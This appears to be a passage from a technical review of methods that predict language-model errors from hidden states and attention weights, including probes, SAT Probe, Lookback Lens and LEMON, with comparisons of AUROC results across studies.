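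AUROC = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If there is only one attempt per problem, λ is 0 and the AUROC depends entirely on comparisons between problems, so even a perfect score can't show on its own that a probe detects how an attempt is going.

To test whether a probe can tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem, Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. He applied it to public solutions by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 256 attempts at each of 128 competition problems. Across problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. When he compared only attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, the AUROC fell to 0.496, with a 95% interval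 of 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed near chance at all ten points he tested, up to 512 tokens.

A probe trained on differences within problems did slightly better, at 0.556 after 32 tokens. Nearly all the early signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. On two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the model had probably done little reasoning in the failed attempts.

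Bulut also tested two small models, with the analysis fixed in advance. A baseline built from the problem's text, topic and human difficulty rating had an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain is −0.05 to 0.17, so it does not rule out a useful improvement.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports a more positive result for Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin probed the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on artificial logic problems, using only attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens.

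Most of this advantage disappeared when Kirin accounted for difficulty. On 1,164 new problems, a baseline that used the token probabilities and six facts about the problem, such as the depth of the proof, had an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.683, and adding them to the baseline gave 0.734. The 95% interval for this gain of 0.053 runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so it is unclear whether the hidden states added anything. Adding only the hidden state from the end of the prompt raised the baseline's AUROC to just 0.709, which suggests that the pre-answer signal contained little beyond the difficulty of the problem.

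But between a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (AUROC 0.740). Difficulty can't explain this result, though it rests on only 73 pairs from 43 problems. The probe seems to have detected how early the model answered. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came earlier than the right one. When it did, the probe picked the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 52% in the other pairs. A simple word-based classifier that saw the same 48 tokens was as good as the probe at telling right from wrong answers to the same problem, so the information was also in the visible text. On grade-school math and on another version of the model, the probe was right in 53% and 57% of pairs, which isn't clearly better than chance.

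Kirin and Bulut conflict less than they seem to. Both found that difficulty accounts for much of the probe performance across problems. Both also found some information about individual attempts, at least part of which came from attempts in which the model answered too soon.

### Another model reading the same question

The control most relevant to self-knowledge replaces a model's hidden states with another model's. For example, one probe uses Llama's hidden states to predict whether Llama will answer correctly, and another uses Gemma's hidden states to predict the same thing. If the two probes predict equally well, the signal may just be information about the question.

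Like the early comparison by Kadavath and colleagues, two studies from 2025, by Seo and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, found little that was specific to one model. Outside models could predict a model's correctness about as well as methods using its own hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests can miss real self-knowledge because models tend to fail on the same questions. In their data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. If Gemma's hidden states contain a signal about what Gemma knows, that signal will also predict Llama's success quite well, which could hide any advantage from using Llama's own hidden states.

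They therefore trained probes on all questions, using the hidden state at the question's final token, and ran an additional test on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the AUROC from a model's own hidden states minus the best AUROC from another model's hidden states, averaged over layers.

| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
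|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Across all questions, only Gemma's own hidden states had an advantage in predicting its success. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so Gemma probably just represents questions better. On questions where the models disagreed, every model's own hidden states had a small advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and all eight differences were statistically significant. The advantage was less consistent on Mintaka, a third set of factual questions. There was no advantage on competition math, and the other models' hidden states were usually better predictors on a set of grade-school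 problems.

The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15. This fits the idea that middle layers retrieve facts specific to the model. In mathematics, difficulty seems to depend more on the problem's structure, which any capable model can represent.

These results are the best evidence that a pre-answer probe can detect something specific to the model, but the effect is very small. Ashuach and colleagues report each difference as a share of the gap between the other model's score and 1. Those shares imply that probes on a model's own hidden states had AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements, and about 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layers. When shared difficulty no longer helps, the probes lose almost all of the predictive performance they showed on the full test sets.

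The test also puts Gemma's hidden states at a disadvantage in predicting Llama's errors. When exactly one of the two models is right, a signal that Gemma will succeed implies that Llama will fail. A probe trained on all questions has learned the opposite, because the models usually succeed together. Some of the apparent advantage of Llama's hidden states may therefore come from Gemma-specific information that leads the probe to the wrong prediction. That would still be evidence of model-specific information, but it would exaggerate how much Llama's own hidden states help. The test may also miss some model-specific signal, because probes trained on all questions learn mostly shared difficulty.

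The same control can be run with fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of data to predict their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior just as well as the other model predicted its own. The predictions were about how a model would respond to altered prompts, not whether its answers were right.

An earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues did find that models had an advantage in predicting their own behavior. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes how a model could get this advantage through self-simulation, by computing its answer internally and then reporting some property of it. Another model can't simulate it as well, because its own answers would be different. But self-simulation only gives a model early access to its own answer. A model that is about to give the wrong year for Thabo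 Mbeki's birth could predict that it will give that year and still have no indication that the year is wrong.

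## Recalling an association versus knowing the truth

A model that gives the wrong year for someone's birth may have retrieved it in much the same way as it would have retrieved the right one. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that probes miss many such errors. Their argument depends on three claims:

1. Hidden states differ according to whether the model is drawing on associations it has stored with the subject of the question.
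2. Some wrong answers draw on stored associations, just as correct answers do.
3. Hidden states contain little else that separates right answers from wrong ones.

If all three claims are true, a probe should not be able to distinguish between correct answers and wrong answers that come from stored associations. The conclusion depends on the last claim because a model could retrieve "Chicago" when asked for Barack Obama's birthplace and still represent, somewhere in its hidden states, that Chicago is only where he worked.

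### Two ways to get a birthplace wrong

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama spent much of his career there, and the two names appear together in many texts. This is an associated hallucination, an error that comes from a strong but misleading association with the subject. If the model instead answered "Tulsa", a city with no special connection to him, the error would be an unassociated hallucination. Models mostly make unassociated errors about people they have learned little about. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, a model gives Portland as the birthplace of one Brenda Johnston.

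The paper also gives an example where the Chicago association supposedly produces a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago. But he taught law there and studied elsewhere, so this answer is another associated error.

The experiment itself left out cities, because a model can reasonably name a city, a state or a country when asked where something is. Cheang and colleagues instead asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata. They sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject's name. To measure this, they blocked attention to the name and compared the model's next-token probabilities before (p) and after (q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

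JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p · log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q · log₂(q / m), where m = (p + q) / 2

The sums run over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no tokens in common. Cheang and colleagues called an error associated if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

| Answers | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
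| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall but were much more common for famous people. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among the least viewed subjects, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors.

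### Hidden states behind the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues tested the first claim with three interventions. They corrupted the hidden states of the subject's tokens, blocked attention from the last token to the subject, and corrupted the hidden states of the last token. All three changed the model's output in similar ways for correct answers and associated errors, and had less effect on unassociated errors.

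Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels guaranteed the result for attention. They regard the other two interventions as independent confirmation, but this is doubtful for the one that corrupts the subject's tokens. Those tokens can affect the last position only through attention, so corrupting them tests nearly the same dependence that the labels already measure.

The geometry of the hidden states is better evidence. In Llama's middle layers, the vectors for subjects were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same length for associated errors as for correct answers. At the last token, Cheang and colleagues compared hidden states within each group using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the early layers, the average was about 0.9 in every group. By layer 25, it had dropped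 to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. They suggest that facts about different people push the hidden states apart, and that when the model has few such facts, the states mostly reflect the wording the prompts share.

They also computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two groups form separate clusters. The score was 0.40 for unassociated errors versus correct answers, and 0.00 for associated errors versus correct answers. So associated errors don't form a separate cluster from correct answers, but the two could still differ along one of the thousands of directions in the hidden states.

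### How well detectors did on each kind

Cheang and colleagues looked for such a direction by training a separate probe for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for Llama, along with those of two simpler predictors.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
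| Hidden states of the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral, the probe on the final token scored 0.92 and 0.63. Agreement between repeated answers was also a much weaker signal of associated errors than of unassociated ones.

These scores support the view that probes mainly detect recall. But 0.69 is above chance (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72), so Cheang and colleagues go slightly too far in calling standard detectors "ineffective" on associated errors. Some of the 0.69 could still come from the type of question. If associated errors are more common in questions about mothers than in questions about birth dates, for example, a probe could score above chance by detecting which of the two the prompt asks about. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same type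 of question would rule this out.

Similar caution applies to the high scores on unassociated errors. Page views alone scored 0.87, so entity familiarity could explain much of the probes' success.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to others. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had originally answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead only raised the 28% to 33%. This was a brief fine-tuning run on 2,000 examples, so longer training might do better.

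### What the labels select

The divergence that separates the two kinds of error also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose that blocking attention to Obama's name reduces the probability of "Chicago" to 0.1, and count all other answers as a single alternative. The divergence is 0.53 if the probability started at 0.9 but only 0.05 if it started at 0.3, even though the model associated Chicago with Obama in both cases. The cutoff therefore tends to put high-confidence errors in the associated group and low-confidence errors in the unassociated group.

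This partly explains why token probabilities failed to distinguish associated errors from correct answers. The AUROCs of 0.49 for Llama and 0.46 for Mistral are what we would expect if the labeling method selected errors in which the models were about as confident as in their correct answers, or slightly more so. The name "unassociated" is also misleading, because the cutoff is an average over correct answers. Many correct answers therefore fall below it too, and an error below it may still draw on some stored information.

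A model's answer can also depend on a person's name even when the model has stored nothing about that person. For example, it might guess a father's first name from the language of the child's surname. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such associations in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, then trained small language models on some of the profiles. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how often the surname determined an attribute. As they raised it, detectors that had worked well, including linear probes, became much less accurate.

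They then tested existing models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the entities in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector got worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap, out of five. This is good evidence that Cheang and colleagues' result doesn't depend on their labels or on the two models they tested. But Wikipedia overlap is a crude measure because it can't distinguish a misleading association from a true one.

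The evidence for larger models and longer texts is less specific. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues found that hidden states were highly predictive of whether long answers were factual, and they tested models with up to 405 billion parameters. However, a probe could perform well overall and still perform poorly on associated errors.

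### Knowing the facts and choosing the wrong answer

Independent evidence indicates that some errors come from misleading associations rather than missing facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose which of two scientists fitted a description, and separately asked them the two factual questions needed to decide. In one setting, a Claude model answered both factual questions correctly for 76% of the items, yet chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These errors accounted for 61% of its wrong choices.

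In one example from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chooses Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, even though Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label is more strongly linked to Clapton than to Stewart, and that this link outweighs the condition about the All-Stars.

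One experiment tested whether the frequency of an association matters by further training three models on facts about pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared several facts, but the training text mentioned one of those facts more often for one person than for the other. The greater the imbalance, the more the models favored that person when the fact appeared in a question. The effect was large in Ministral 3 and small in Llama 3.2.

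Strong associations were about equally common for right and wrong answers. Tong and colleagues had models write freely about each scientist and counted how often a keyword from the question appeared. The keyword appeared more often in text about the scientist whose profile it came from than in text about the alternative, by 34 percentage points on questions the model got wrong and 32 points on those it got right. A detector that measured only the strength of an association would therefore predict errors poorly.

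But the same experiments suggest that some of these errors can be detected. Tong and colleagues removed the most influential keyword and measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed. After an error, the preference often shifted toward the correct answer. After a correct answer, the model more often had no clear preference. A detector based on these changes had an AUROC of 0.910 on questions where the model had learned the relevant facts. The detector needs two candidate answers and extra runs of the model, so a probe can't read this signal from the original prompt.

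Later tokens and better probes may also help. Cheang and colleagues took the final token's hidden state only from the last layer, while many other experiments found that earlier layers worked better. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) trained probes at the final answer token to separate correct answers from errors on questions the model had consistently answered correctly under another prompt. These probes lost less than 5 percentage points when the style of prompt changed. However, the model's errors came from rewording the prompt and may not be associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' sense.

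### Confident errors in financial questions

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, reports a result that seems to contradict Cheang and colleagues. He gave three models excerpts from companies' financial filings and asked for figures such as a percentage change. He counted an answer as confident if the model gave the same answer in all eight further samples. On FinQA, a set of about 6,100 such questions, 15 to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

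The table gives AUROCs for detecting these errors. The output signals are the probabilities of the answer's tokens and the model's judgment of whether its own answer is true.

| Model | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe that runs before the answer reads the last prompt token and scores 0.70 to 0.73, close to the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors in Llama. Wang presents his figures as a clear advantage over output signals, while Cheang and colleagues present theirs as a sign that detection is unreliable. Both descriptions are fair, because the probes predict errors better than output signals do but still misrank more than a quarter of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

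The errors also differ in kind. In 38 to 53% of the confident errors, the model found the right figures but calculated incorrectly. In another 27 to 38%, it left out a figure it needed, for example by using the wrong year. All the necessary information was in the filing, so few of these errors resemble giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace. Wang's results show that confident errors can be partly detectable, but Wang didn't test whether a probe can tell a true association from a misleading one.

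As with other pre-answer probes, question difficulty may explain much of the signal. In a pilot test on 800 questions, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still scored 0.625, using only surface features of the text. Probes trained on either FinQA or TAT-QA, two sets of financial questions, scored 0.07 to 0.16 lower when tested on the other set, which usually left them below the output signals. Even when Wang trained the pre-answer probe on TAT-QA itself, it scored only 0.59 to 0.64 on confident answers.

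### What an average score can hide

Given one detector and one set of correct answers, the AUROC over all errors is a weighted average:

AUROC(all) = w · AUROC(associated) + (1 − w) · AUROC(unassociated)

Here w is the share of errors that are associated, which is 0.16 in Cheang and colleagues' data for Llama. With that share, a detector that scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. If it did no better than chance on associated errors, its overall score would still be 0.86. A test set with many obscure people would make the overall score even less sensitive to this failure. Yet associated errors are the errors users are least likely to notice, because they sound confident and plausible. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two scores separately.

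An average can also understate how useful a detector is. Wang calculated how many errors a company would catch on FinQA if it could review only 20% of the answers. He compared his pre-answer probe with a classifier trained on all the output signals.

| Model | All errors: output signals | All errors: pre-answer probe | Confident errors: output signals | Confident errors: pre-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
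| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 33% | 11% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 39% | 22% | 34% |

For Llama, a company that looked only at the total would choose the output signals and miss 89% of the confident errors instead of 70%.

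## Attention to constraint and context tokens

Cheang and colleagues tested a detector that used only the model's attention to the subject's name, and it caught unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe. Attention weights are simpler than hidden states. The weights a head assigns from one position add up to 1, so a weight of 0.2 on "Obama" means that a fifth of the head's mixture comes from that token. If a model answers a question about Obama while giving his name almost no attention, it probably isn't using any facts it has stored about him.

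### Questions as sets of constraints

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, treat a factual question as a list of conditions that the answer has to meet. The words that name a condition are its constraint tokens. A question adapted from one of their datasets has two constraints, marked here in bold:

Name a book by **Ernest Hemingway** published in **1923–1939**.

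*The Sun Also Rises* (1926) meets both conditions. *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) meets only the first, and *The Great Gatsby* (1925) only the second. Ordinary grading marks the last two answers wrong without recording which condition each one fails.

Each constraint k consists of its tokens C(k) and a check V(k), which gives 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is correct if every check gives 1. "Who directed *Titanic*?" has a single constraint, as do most of the questions in earlier sections.

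This view also helps explain why some questions are harder than others. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked models for words with a given first and last letter, the models did worse on letter pairs that few English words fit.

### SAT Probe

SAT Probe, short for constraint satisfaction probe, predicts separately for each constraint whether the coming answer will meet it. It works in four steps:

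1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention weight from the last position to each constraint token, for every head in every layer.
2. For each head, keep the largest of these weights as the value for the whole constraint. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", most of the attention goes to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.", so the last token of the name alone would be misleading.
3. Feed these values into a logistic regression that predicts whether the answer will meet the constraint. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 values.
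4. If the question has several constraints, multiply their predicted probabilities.

In symbols, with A(k) as the list of values for constraint k,

p(k) = σ(w · A(k) + b)

p(correct) = p(1) · p(2) · …

If the probe gives 0.9 for Hemingway and 0.3 for the dates, the predicted chance of a correct answer is the product, 0.27. Multiplying treats the constraints as independent, which is doubtful here because a model that knows little about Hemingway will probably also get his publication dates wrong.

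An attention weight is only part of what a token passes on. The full attention contribution of constraint token c, through head h of layer l, is the vector

contribution(c, l, h) = A(c, l, h) · x(c, l−1) · W_V · W_O

where x(c, l−1) is the token's hidden state from the layer below, and W_V and W_O are matrices the head learned in training. They determine what information the head copies and how it writes that information into the residual stream. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the length of this vector in their exploratory work and in a second version of the probe. The main version uses the weights alone.

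SAT Probe uses a pre-answer signal, but the prompts make this easier than it would be in an ordinary chat. They include the beginning of the reply, such as "The player was born in", so the last position comes immediately before the year. A chat model that writes its own reply may produce several words before the fact, and the attention at the end of the user's question may be less informative.

### How SAT Probe compares with the model's confidence

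Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested SAT Probe with the three sizes of Llama 2 on ten datasets totaling more than 40,000 prompts. They compared it with confidence, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and with the popularity of the entity, measured by the number of site links on its Wikidata page. The table gives AUROCs for the 70-billion-parameter model. "Combined" uses both the attention values and confidence.

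| Question | Prompts | SAT Probe | Confidence | Popularity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 13,631 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Movie's director | 12,197 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Football team's founding year | 8,825 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Song's performer | 2,813 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Person's citizenship | 958 | 0.78 | 0.58 | – | 0.70 |
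| Person's mother tongue | 919 | 0.98 | 0.82 | – | 0.97 |
| Location of headquarters | 756 | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | 0.77 |
| Book by author and date | 1,492 | 0.84 | 0.76 | – | 0.86 |
| Word by first and last letter | 1,352 | 0.77 | 0.66 | – | 0.80 |
| Nobel winner by birthplace | 1,290 | 0.71 | 0.75 | – | 0.73 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call SAT Probe and confidence comparable, which is fair on average, but which one did better varied with the type of question. On single-constraint questions, confidence did better in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. SAT Probe did better in six, all on citizenship or mother tongue. A person's name often suggests a nationality, so on these two datasets the probe may partly detect the nationality a name suggests, such as French or Russian, and which nationalities the model tends to get wrong. On questions with two constraints, SAT Probe did better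 in six of nine combinations.

Attention has some practical advantages over answer probability, even where it predicts errors less accurately. The probability isn't available until the model has produced the answer, and it is a single number for the whole answer, whereas SAT Probe can indicate which condition is likely to fail. When the 70-billion-parameter model had to name a word, it got the first letter right 85% of the time and the last letter only 32% of the time. Separate probes predicted these two outcomes with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.75.

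The probe can also predict errors partway through the forward pass, the single run through all the layers that produces the next token. For the two smaller models, attention from the first half of the layers usually predicted errors about as well as attention from all of them. A system could therefore stop halfway on questions the model is likely to get wrong, which would save about half the computing time on those questions. For the largest model, the later layers improved the predictions more.

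Whether stopping the model before it answers is sensible depends on how often it would be wrong. Llama 2 7B got essentially all of the fifth of song questions that SAT Probe scored lowest wrong, so stopping on those would have lost almost no correct answers. On the lowest-scored fifth of movie questions, the 70-billion-parameter model got only 34% wrong, even when the probe used every layer, so stopping would have lost about two right answers for each wrong one it prevented.

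### Lookback Lens

When a user supplies a document, a model can make a different kind of mistake, by writing something that the document doesn't support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect such mistakes from how a model divides its attention between the supplied context and the words it has already written. For each head, they compute a lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = mean(context) / [mean(context) + mean(new)]

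Here mean(context) is the average attention weight per context token, and mean(new) is the average per newly generated token.

If 200 context tokens share 0.6 of a head's attention and 20 new tokens share the other 0.4, the average attention per token is 0.6 / 200 = 0.003 for the context and 0.4 / 20 = 0.02 for the new tokens. The ratio is then 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.02), or about 0.13. It is low even though most of the attention goes to the context, because each new token gets nearly seven times as much as each context token. The ratio also depends on the length of the answer. With the same split after 100 new tokens, it would be about 0.43.

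The ratio can't be computed until the model has generated at least one token, because the average for new tokens would require dividing by zero. Lookback Lens therefore can't predict an error from the prompt alone. It can flag a likely error while the model is writing, which may be early enough to stop or replace a bad sentence.

To train the detector, Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and it agreed with human annotators on 97% of 70 sampled summaries. A logistic regression classified passages using the average lookback ratio of each of the 1,024 heads. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best of three hidden-state classifiers, each using a different layer, when the training and test tasks differed.

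| Training task → test task | Passages | Lookback Lens | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | Marked in advance | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Summaries → questions | Marked in advance | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Questions → summaries | Eight-token windows | 0.661 | 0.583 |
| Summaries → questions | Eight-token windows | 0.660 | 0.594 |

The eight-token windows are the realistic case, because no one marks suspicious passages while the model is writing. On the task they were trained on, the hidden-state classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for Lookback Lens. Their AUROCs fell below 0.6 on the other task, which suggests that they had mostly learned features of the training data. Lookback Lens fell less, to 0.66, but that is still a weak basis for interrupting an answer.

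The detector was more useful for choosing between alternatives. Chuang and colleagues had the model repeatedly sample eight continuations, each eight tokens long, and keep the one with the best score. On 1,000 articles from a different news dataset, this raised the share of accurate summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing with the hidden-state classifiers didn't improve the summaries, so the gain didn't come just from sampling more text. An existing model for checking whether one text supports another did about as well (59.0%), but it was trained on about 731,000 labeled examples.

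### Attention-based detectors in 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods summarize the attention weights in other ways. One from 2025 uses the eigenvalues of the attention matrix, and *HalluZig* (2026) tracks how the pattern of connections between tokens changes from layer to layer. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that failures in mathematical reasoning tended to come with sudden increases in how widely attention was spread. Their measure improved on detectors based on the model's output by up to 0.076 in AUROC, though they tested only two small Qwen models. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's attention probe instead learns its own weights over the prompt's tokens and doesn't use the ones the model computes.

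It isn't clear that attention is a better source of error signals than hidden states. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) adapted Lookback Lens to questions without a supplied document by measuring attention to the system prompt, the question, the marker that opens the reply and the answer so far. They compared the adapted method with two classifiers, one using the hidden state of the answer's last token and the other using word probabilities computed at each layer. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four datasets.

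| Model | Attention | Hidden states | Layer-by-layer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 73.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4 | 72.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75.0 | 74.9 | 64.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.4 | 73.9 | 63.9 |

Detectors using attention did slightly worse than those using hidden states for three of the four models. When Mi and colleagues trained the detectors for Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets and tested them on the fourth, attention did better by about four points on multiple-choice questions and was within one point of hidden states on the other three datasets. All these detectors used the finished answer.

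#### Transfer to unseen models

A detector that works on a new model without new labels would avoid the need to collect and grade answers again for every release. Chuang and colleagues moved Lookback Lens from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter one by fitting a linear map between the two models' attention heads. On questions about documents, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.933 for one trained on the larger model. Fitting the map required no new labels, but both models had to process the same texts.

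Such a map is necessary because heads are numbered arbitrarily. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads, along with their matrices, leaves the model's output unchanged. Head 13 in one model therefore need not correspond to head 13 in another. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single hallucinated token run through Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the lookback ratios of identically numbered heads had a correlation of only 0.04.

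LEMON is a neural network designed to address this problem. It treats the text as a graph in which each token is a node and the attention from one token to an earlier one is a connection. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change its score, so it has to learn patterns that don't depend on a head's number. It updates the score after every new token.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, training LEMON on five and testing it on the sixth until each model had been the test model. The task was to find unsupported tokens in texts written from supplied material.

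| Detector | Mean AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| LEMON, better version | 0.694 |
| Token probabilities | 0.598 |
| Lookback Lens with matched heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |

The hidden-state probe's failure isn't surprising, because the entries of two models' hidden states don't correspond any better than their attention heads do, and the researchers only padded the vectors to a common length. Attention explains only part of LEMON's lead over token probabilities. LEMON also uses those probabilities, and a version that used nothing else still scored 0.645, so about half of the improvement over the simple baseline came from learning patterns in the probabilities. A version that used only attention scored 0.656, so the two signals seem about equally useful and partly complementary.

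LEMON was trained only on texts based on supplied material, but it also worked to some extent on questions that models answered from memory. Over ten combinations of dataset and model, all with new models of at most 7 billion parameters, its mean AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities. Each combination had only 53 to 100 test answers, and the results varied widely, from 0.55 for Phi-4-mini, where token probabilities did better, to 0.79 for a small SmolLM2 model. These results are good evidence that many models share some attention patterns related to errors. However, LEMON is not yet a reliable detector, and like Lookback Lens, it works only after the answer has begun.

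### From low attention to a wrong answer

SAT Probe began with the observation that models gave more attention to the constraints when they answered correctly. There are several possible explanations for this, one of which is that a model fails because it gives too little attention to part of the question.

Popularity could make a model both attend more to a person's name and answer more questions about them correctly, because models are usually trained on more text about famous people. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a basketball player's popularity from attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. SAT Probe did better than popularity, as measured by site links, in all 12 comparisons, so site links don't account for everything it detects. But its lead was sometimes as small as 0.01. When they trained one probe on all the single-constraint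 datasets, it did worse than popularity on football teams for the largest model (0.71 compared with 0.76). Site links are only a rough guide to what was in the training data.

A better test would compare equally popular players, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't do. They also didn't change the attention to see whether the answers improved, though they suggest this for future work. In experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced the attention that attribute-extracting heads gave to a name. This fits the idea that low attention can result from not recognizing the entity.

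Attention weights are also an imperfect measure of information flow. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.5 and another a weight of 0.05, but the vectors it copies from them have lengths of 0.2 and 10. The contributions have lengths of 0.1 and 0.5, so the token with a tenth of the weight contributes five times as much. This matters in practice because of attention sinks, tokens that collect a disproportionate share of the attention. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier detectors implicitly depend on these sinks. Their own classifier takes only attention weights as input, yet it relies mostly on sinks from which the model copies large vectors.

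SAT Probe predicted errors about equally well from attention weights and from contributions. Contributions did as well or slightly better on most single-constraint questions, and usually slightly worse on questions with two constraints. Weights can therefore be good enough for predicting errors even if they don't accurately show where the answer came from.

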